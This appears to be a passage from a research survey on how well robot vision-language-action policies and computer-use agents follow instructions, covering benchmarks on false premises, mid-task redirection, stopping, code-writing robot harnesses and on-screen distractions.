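Some policies attempt the usual movement even when the object is missing. Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from a LIBERO scene and then asked for it. The arm reached for the place where the bottle normally stood and closed its gripper there.

According to Guo and colleagues, the Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA) method checks instructions for false premises and corrects them. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) covers false premises such as spatial relations that don't hold in the scene, physically impossible actions and instructions that contradict themselves. It also tests whether a warning in the prompt makes the robot hold back only from requests with false premises or from valid ones too.

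That second risk also arises in navigation, where the requested object may be in another room. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests agents on instructions to find objects that don't exist. An agent can search indefinitely, but one that has learned to report "not found" may give up too early.

Jang and colleagues tried three ways to keep a robot still when it has no proper task:

- **Telling it not to move.** They put "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. This stopped none of the six models, and in three of them it increased the number of unrequested tasks. It also reduced SmolVLA's success with ordinary instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.
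- **Comparing two predictions.** A program compares the first movement the model predicts with the instruction to the one it predicts with an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. This worked well for five models when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". With π0.5, it blocked 22.0% of ordinary instructions and let 34.0% of the "xxx" trials through.
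- **Training it to hold still.** They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on examples that paired empty, vague or random text with no movement. It then completed no tasks when given such text, although in two of three training runs the arm often drifted more than 5 cm. When the instruction named a missing object, it still moved every time and completed a task in 66% to 70% of trials.

The fine-tuned model had learned what text without a task looks like, but not to check whether the robot could carry out a request.

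### Changing the task midway

A person may also change their mind while the robot is working. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving toward an oven to close it when the instruction changes to "put the bowl in the sink". The robot may go on to close the oven, even though it can do either task when it starts from the beginning. The researchers call the ability to switch tasks partway through "steerability", and found that current policies commonly lack it.

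The way demonstrations are recorded may explain this. The training data contains hardly any examples in which the robot arm reaches the stove knob and then does something else, so a policy can fit the data without checking whether the instruction has changed.

Consistent with this, *ReSteer* links poor steerability to a lack of overlap between the movements for different tasks in the training data. Its method estimates how steerable a policy is at each point without running whole trials, then generates new movements from the points where steerability is low and trains the policy on them. Over 18,000 simulated trials on LIBERO, this improved steerability by 11%.

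Some changes of instruction work. Li successfully switched π0 from one familiar instruction to another halfway through a task, but the second instruction continued the task, using the object the robot had just picked up. The training data probably contains fewer examples of abandoning one task for another.

### Stopping

Stopping is the most important change an operator can ask for, but none of these studies measured how a VLA responds when someone says or types "stop" during a task. The closest evidence is from *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied policies that have learned not to do a particular task.

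Researchers retrained OpenVLA-OFT with several methods to suppress one LIBERO task at a time. They then let the original policy begin the task and handed control to the retrained one, either shortly after the gripper started to close or about halfway between that point and the end of the task. Some retrained policies that didn't turn on the stove when they started from the beginning turned it on in every trial when they took over at the later point. The table shows average results on the LIBERO tasks after a takeover.

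| Training | Finished the prohibited task | Dropped something or had another physical incident |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Redirecting the model's internal states (RMU) | 50.6% | 14.4% |
| Penalizing the demonstrated movements (NPO-RT) | 31.9% | 19.9% |
| Learning to return to the starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Learning to hold still (SAFI) | 1.3% | 0.0% |

A robot can leave a task unfinished without stopping safely, for example by dropping what it was holding. SAFI, the researchers' own method, avoids this by teaching the robot to hold still. In the demonstrations of the prohibited task, it replaces every arm movement with no movement and keeps the gripper as it was. After a takeover, the object in the gripper moved only about 3 cm on average in two of the suites, and the policy's success on its other tasks hardly changed.

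However, SAFI trains a permanent ban on one task. The instruction in these trials still asked for the prohibited task, and nobody told the robot to stop. The researchers also included only tasks in which holding still was safe. A robot gripping an unstable object might need to put it down before stopping.

A VLA may not respond reliably to "stop". Ordinary demonstrations don't show an arm halting mid-task because of a new instruction. In Jang and colleagues' tests, "do not move" didn't keep the robot still even when it was given before the robot started. A policy also takes in a new instruction only when it replans, so an arm run by π0 could keep moving for up to 0.8 seconds even if the model processed the word correctly.

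A stop function doesn't have to depend on the VLA, because a button or a separate program that listens for the word "stop" can override the VLA's movements directly. When Jang and colleagues' program did this, the arm moved at most a few millimeters over a whole trial, whatever the VLA predicted. A listening program still has to recognize the word, but its reliability can be tested separately from the robot's ability to follow instructions.

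### Which failures an operator will notice

If a robot lacks a skill, the failure is usually easy to see, because the gripper slips or the drawer stays shut. A robot that does its habitual task instead of the requested one can look reliable for a long time. Suppose that 95% of requests are for the middle cup and the robot always picks up the middle cup. It will be right 95% of the time, as often as a robot that understands every request but drops one cup in 20, but it will be wrong every time someone asks for a different cup. The operator has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of seeing no mistake in the first 20 requests.

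Broken conditions are even harder to notice because the result looks right. In RoboInF's divider task, π0.5 delivered the bottle in every trial, but in more than half of them it used the wrong arm or took the wrong route. Someone who checked only the destination would have seen no failures. If the operator mostly asks for the route the robot usually takes, even watching the whole movement won't reveal that the instruction had no effect.

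An operator can find these problems with a counterfactual test, by asking for an unusual object, route or arm in a familiar scene and checking each condition separately from the result. The operator can also try an empty instruction and a request for something that isn't there, with nothing fragile or dangerous within the agent's reach.

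## General-purpose models that control robots and computer screens

VLAs learn both their movements and their habits from robot demonstrations. General-purpose models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-6 can now read an instruction, look at camera images and control a robot without demonstrations, so they could not have learned from them that the middle cup is the usual target.

Whether this solves the problem depends on what turns the model's decisions into movement. The model can control the arm directly, by writing control code or calling fixed motor skills such as grasping and placing. It can also send short commands to a learned policy such as π0.5, which may have its own habits. On a computer, the model controls the mouse and keyboard.

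### Writing code for a robot arm

The strongest results so far come from AMP1, a system from Apple that Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*. AMP1 is a harness, meaning the software that connects a model to a robot's cameras and motors. It has no built-in skills for grasping, placing or pushing. The model works in a loop:

1. It writes Python code that fetches the instruction, the camera images and a list of nearby objects with their sizes and positions.
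2. It writes code for a movement, as a timed series of gripper positions and angles with commands to open or close.
3. The harness works out the joint movements and refuses any that are too fast or out of reach. The arm carries out the rest.
4. The model checks new images and the gripper's sensors, then decides what to do next.

In one trial, Claude Opus 5.5 put a banana in a bowl in eight turns. After the arm lifted the banana, a change in the gripper's reading suggested that the banana had slipped or rotated. The model located the bowl again and allowed for the banana hanging lower than planned, so that it would clear the rim.

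RoboLab-120 is a simulated benchmark with 120 tasks. Each task has a default instruction, a vague one that leaves out the names or features of objects, and a specific one that includes them. With Gemini 4 Argon, AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of trials with default instructions, 84.0% with vague ones and 87.1% with specific ones. With Opus 5.5, the rates were 82.8%, 79.8% and 82.8%. Vague instructions lowered the success rate much more for π0.5, from 28.0% to 15.2%, and for FLUX 3 Action, a world-action model, from 42.9% to 28.4%.

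Not every learned policy is sensitive to vague wording. BiMind v0.5, the best VLA on the benchmark's leaderboard, succeeded in 49.2% of trials with default instructions, and its score varied by only about 3 points across the three kinds of instruction. As with reworded instructions, a steady score doesn't prove that a robot is using the words.

LIBERO-PRO is a better test, because its objects swap places or its instructions name a different object. AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 95.2% of 3,000 trials, compared with 34.9% for a fine-tuned π0.5. AMP1 succeeded in more than 99% of trials in the Object and Spatial suites, and its lowest score was 81.4%, in Goal scenes with swapped objects. In almost all the failed Goal trials, the model ended the task after assessing it as complete. Some instructions were ambiguous, for example about which side of the stove is the front, and people who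 reviewed the failures found the model's interpretation reasonable.

On a real robot arm, AMP1 with Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks, compared with 49 for FLUX 3 Action and 30 for π0.5. When asked to put all the tools except the hammer in a bin, AMP1 succeeded in all nine trials, π0.5 in three and FLUX 3 Action in two. Both learned policies sometimes picked up the hammer. AMP1 could recover after a collision stopped the arm, while the other two systems' trials ended there. When such collisions also ended AMP1's trials, it still succeeded in 94.

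Few of AMP1's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the instruction. Bagherieh and colleagues examined every failure with RoboLab's default instructions and found a misread instruction in 9 of 1,200 trials with Opus 5.5 and 4 of 1,200 with Gemini 4 Argon. Most of these misreadings were about whether a particular green utensil counted as a spoon.

The main drawback is speed. Successful trials on the real arm took 280 seconds on average, and the model spent 211 of those reasoning. The model also can't revise a movement while the arm is carrying it out, so a correction from the operator would probably have to wait until the movement ended. The arm therefore needs a separate stop button, just as it would with a VLA.

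### How the harness and motor skills affect the score

A general model's score on a robot benchmark depends heavily on the harness. Astranomy, another system that lets a general model control an arm, has the model choose one small movement at a time and doesn't let it run code. On the same 30 RoboLab tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 25.3% of trials with Astranomy and 84.7% with AMP1. The lower score therefore can't mean that the model didn't understand the tasks.

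When Bagherieh and colleagues added ready-made routines for grasping and placing to AMP1, the weakest of 13 models gained 17.6 points, while the four strongest lost up to 7.5. A routine may retry a failed grasp internally and report only whether it worked. This hides errors that a strong model could have corrected, but a weak model is usually better off with the routine.

Success rates also varied widely between models, from 12.8% to 85.6% with the basic harness. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 35.2% of trials, but its rate varied by about 1 point between default, vague and specific instructions, so its failures probably had more to do with controlling the arm than with the wording.

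Scores are much lower in RoboInF, which measures completion and compliance separately. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Flash the same fixed set of motor skills. Each model chooses a skill and an arm and marks target points in the camera image. A program then uses the depth at those points to plan and carry out the movement.

| Model | Completed the task | Met every condition |
|---|---|---|
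| GPT-6 Astra with fixed skills | 28.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash with fixed skills | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| π0.5, no training on RoboInF | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| π0.5, trained on RoboInF | 79.3% | 52.4% |

π0.5 owes its lead to demonstrations of these eight tasks. Without them it almost never succeeded, so GPT-6 Astra did far better than a VLA that was equally new to the benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra's main problem was failing to finish tasks. In seven of the eight tasks, it completed 23.8% of trials on average and met every condition in 20.1%, so when it finished, it had usually done what the instruction said. The other task, which requires shaking a bottle exactly three times, accounts for 8 of the 11 points between GPT-6 Astra's overall completion rate and the rate at which it met every condition. It completed that task in 64.4% of trials but never met every condition, and the trained policies hardly ever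 did either.

The motor skills that both general models shared probably limited their scores, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 57.7% of bottle-placing trials and the generally weaker Qwen3.8-Flash in 59.6%. With other harnesses, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of RoboLab trials, and the GPT-6 agent in Li and colleagues' tests usually followed every instruction. RoboInF's scores are therefore weak evidence about how well these models understand instructions.

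### Sending commands to a learned policy

A general model can send a VLA a command for each step and leave the movements to it. This is faster than reasoning about every movement, but it works only if the VLA follows the commands. In Park and colleagues' tests, ordinary VLAs did worse when a VLM gave them step-by-step instructions.

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained policies to accept more kinds of command. Besides a whole task, a command can specify a subtask ("reach for the carrot"), a motion ("move left"), a point in the image at which to grasp, a path for the gripper, or a combination of these. An automated pipeline turned about 38,000 task labels from the Bridge dataset into nearly 2 million commands. During training, they replaced the usual label with a randomly chosen command that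 fits the current movement.

This method describes the recorded movements in more detail. Unlike CAST, it adds no new movements, so it doesn't directly break the link between a scene and its usual movement. But commands such as "move left" recur across many scenes and tasks, which gives the policy more chances to learn what they mean.

The researchers tested what such a policy could do with good commands by having a person watch the robot and change the command when necessary, at most once every two seconds. When the person could use every kind of command, the robot solved nearly every task. Each kind used alone also worked better than the task's usual label. Pointing worked best for unfamiliar objects, and motion commands worked best for spatial relations. The policy evidently had most of the skills it needed, but often didn't use them when given the usual label.

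The researchers then replaced the person with Gemini 3.0, which received the earlier images and commands and could change its approach when one failed. It did better when it could use every kind of command than when it could only name subtasks. In one trial, the robot was supposed to put a hammer on a towel but kept moving toward a mushroom. Gemini recognized the mistake and commanded the robot to move right and up to the hammer's handle. A planner limited to subtasks could recognize the same mistake but could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot repeated the error.

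So a shortcut in the lower policy can defeat a correct plan. If $\ell$ is the user's instruction, $o$ the robot's observation, $g$ the planner's command and $a$ the movement, the whole system is

$$\pi(a\mid o,\ell)=\sum_g \pi_{\text{plan}}(g\mid o,\ell)\,\pi_{\text{move}}(a\mid o,g)$$

If the lower policy ignores its command $g$, then $\pi_{\text{move}}(a\mid o,g)$ is the same distribution $p(a\mid o)$ for every $g$. Because the planner's probabilities add up to 1, $\pi(a\mid o,\ell)=p(a\mid o)$ as well. The robot then acts on the scene alone, however good the plan is.

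Most policies respond to some commands, so a planner can often find a command that works. HarnessPAI, which uses a VLA fine-tuned on LIBERO, scored 96.5% on LIBERO-PRO, slightly higher than AMP1. It first refined its program on trial runs that overlapped with the test, so the score shows how well it can perform after practice, not how well it would handle a new request.

RoboInF provides a less favorable result. Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 on short commands in the same way, then had Qwen3.8-Flash issue a new command every 20 steps. They compared this with a π0.5 that received the full original instruction throughout. These are selected tasks, with completion first and full compliance second, in percent:

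| Task | Original instruction | Short commands from Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a switch | 88.2 / 69.6 | 94.1 / 2.9 |
| Press three buttons | 92.6 / 62.0 | 91.7 / 25.0 |
| Orient fan | 50.0 / 50.0 | 10.6 / 10.6 |
| Place bottle | 87.5 / 76.9 | 53.8 / 53.8 |
| Carry bottle past divider | 100.0 / 45.6 | 100.0 / 51.8 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 79.3 / 52.4 | 68.2 / 29.4 |

The switch and button tasks account for more than half of the drop in full compliance. In both, the robot completed the task about as often as before but far more often broke other conditions, such as which arm to use. It more often failed to complete the fan and bottle tasks. OpenWAM's full compliance also fell with short commands, from 34.0% to 18.5%.

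The results don't show whether the planner or the policy was at fault. The policy no longer received the original instruction, so if Qwen3.8-Flash left "with the left arm" out of a command, the policy had to fall back on a default. The planner may also have misjudged the scene, as its low scores with fixed skills suggest. Or it may have given correct commands that π0.5 didn't follow. Too little training is an unlikely cause, because the policy with short commands was trained for 50,000 updates and the other for only 30,000.

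Giving the policy correct commands from a person or a scripted program would separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues had a human operator give the commands for their own tasks, and the policy did very well. A system may not do as well if its planner is weaker, or if its instructions include conditions that the planner must repeat in every command.

### Distractions on a computer screen

A model that operates a computer receives a request and a screenshot, then clicks or types. The screen often shows items that could prompt other actions, such as an advertisement with a large button or a notification that covers part of the page.

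Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, tested ten models on 1,198 simulated screenshots with pop-ups, misleading search results, unrelated products or chat messages that suggested another action. Nobody in these scenarios was trying to deceive the agent. GPT-4o chose an action that served the user's goal in 74.3% of cases and followed the distraction in 9.1%, compared with 68.0% and 14.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

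One finding that may have held up better is that telling GPT-4o which actions were available didn't help it choose what the user wanted. On pages with pop-ups, a written list of the available actions almost eliminated invalid ones, but GPT-4o then followed the pop-up in 26.0% of cases, up from 6.5%. A weak agent can seem hard to distract because it rarely manages a valid click. SeeClick, a small model trained for screens, followed only 2.2% of the pop-ups, but 91.2% of its actions were invalid.

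Giving agents an accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on the screen, may help more. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) cites studies in which agents were more robust when they received one along with the screenshot.

Newer benchmarks test agents on whole tasks. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine everyday disruptions to the 369 tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark that runs on a virtual computer. Despite the paper's title, the disruptions don't involve an attacker; they include pop-ups, overlapping windows, accidental clicks and a lost network connection.

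Sun and colleagues report that even minor disruptions can greatly reduce success. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model for operating computers, sometimes clicked on a pop-up even though the button it needed was fully visible. When an accidental click opened a menu, it switched to the menu instead of continuing to create a file. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

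*ENVS* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark, OSWorld-Noisy, in which a simulated second person uses other programs on the same computer. It has 153 kinds of interruption, and the agent can recover from each in a few steps. Both benchmarks measure whether the agent still completes its task. An agent can fail by following a distraction, losing track of a window or running out of steps, so a lower score alone doesn't show that it abandoned the user's request.

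### Familiar layouts

Screen agents could learn where buttons usually are, much as robots learn where the butter usually is. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GUI-Perturbed* with 390 steps from real websites. They changed either the page or the wording of the instruction, and asked three related 7-billion-parameter models to click on the right element.

Shrinking the page to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on absolute positions at a fixed scale, but shrinking also halves the area of each target, so a click that is slightly off is more likely to miss. Their conclusion also fits poorly with another of their tests, in which shuffling the order of buttons and changing the page's style lowered average accuracy by at most 2.8 points. A model that clicked on remembered positions should have done much worse.

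The wording had a far larger effect: accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points when an instruction identified a button by its position relative to something else instead of by name. With these instructions, UI-TARS-1.5 was right 35.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the general model it came from, even though its extra training on screens had made it better at finding named buttons. Narrow training may have reduced its ability to follow other kinds of instructions, as fine-tuning can do to a VLA.

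*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) looked more closely at why models miss. Its 994 test items come in pairs that share a screenshot, but a change in the instruction, such as "left of" to "right of", makes a different element correct. The best of 19 models clicked on the correct element only about 32% of the time. Taken alone, this could suggest that models ignore the relation and click on something prominent.

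The click locations point to another cause: the models used most of the relation words but often couldn't find the right place on the screen. Depending on the model, 60% to 92% of clicks landed on neither of the two elements in question. When a click did land on one of them, it was the correct one 82% to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, near and far, and order in a list. For whether something was inside a panel or partly hidden, the choice was about as good as chance. When Jahin and Parvez marked the two elements on the screenshot, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%. The tests included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which now have successors.

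Screen agents can also follow an instruction too readily. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) tests agents on requests that contradict themselves or don't fit what is on the screen. Agents tend to carry on when they should stop, like the robots that moved after an impossible request. The paper proposes ConflictGuard, which has the agent check the request's logic and the on-screen evidence before acting, and steers it toward stopping when it finds a conflict. ConflictGuard significantly improved how five agents handled conflicting requests without reducing their success on ordinary ones.
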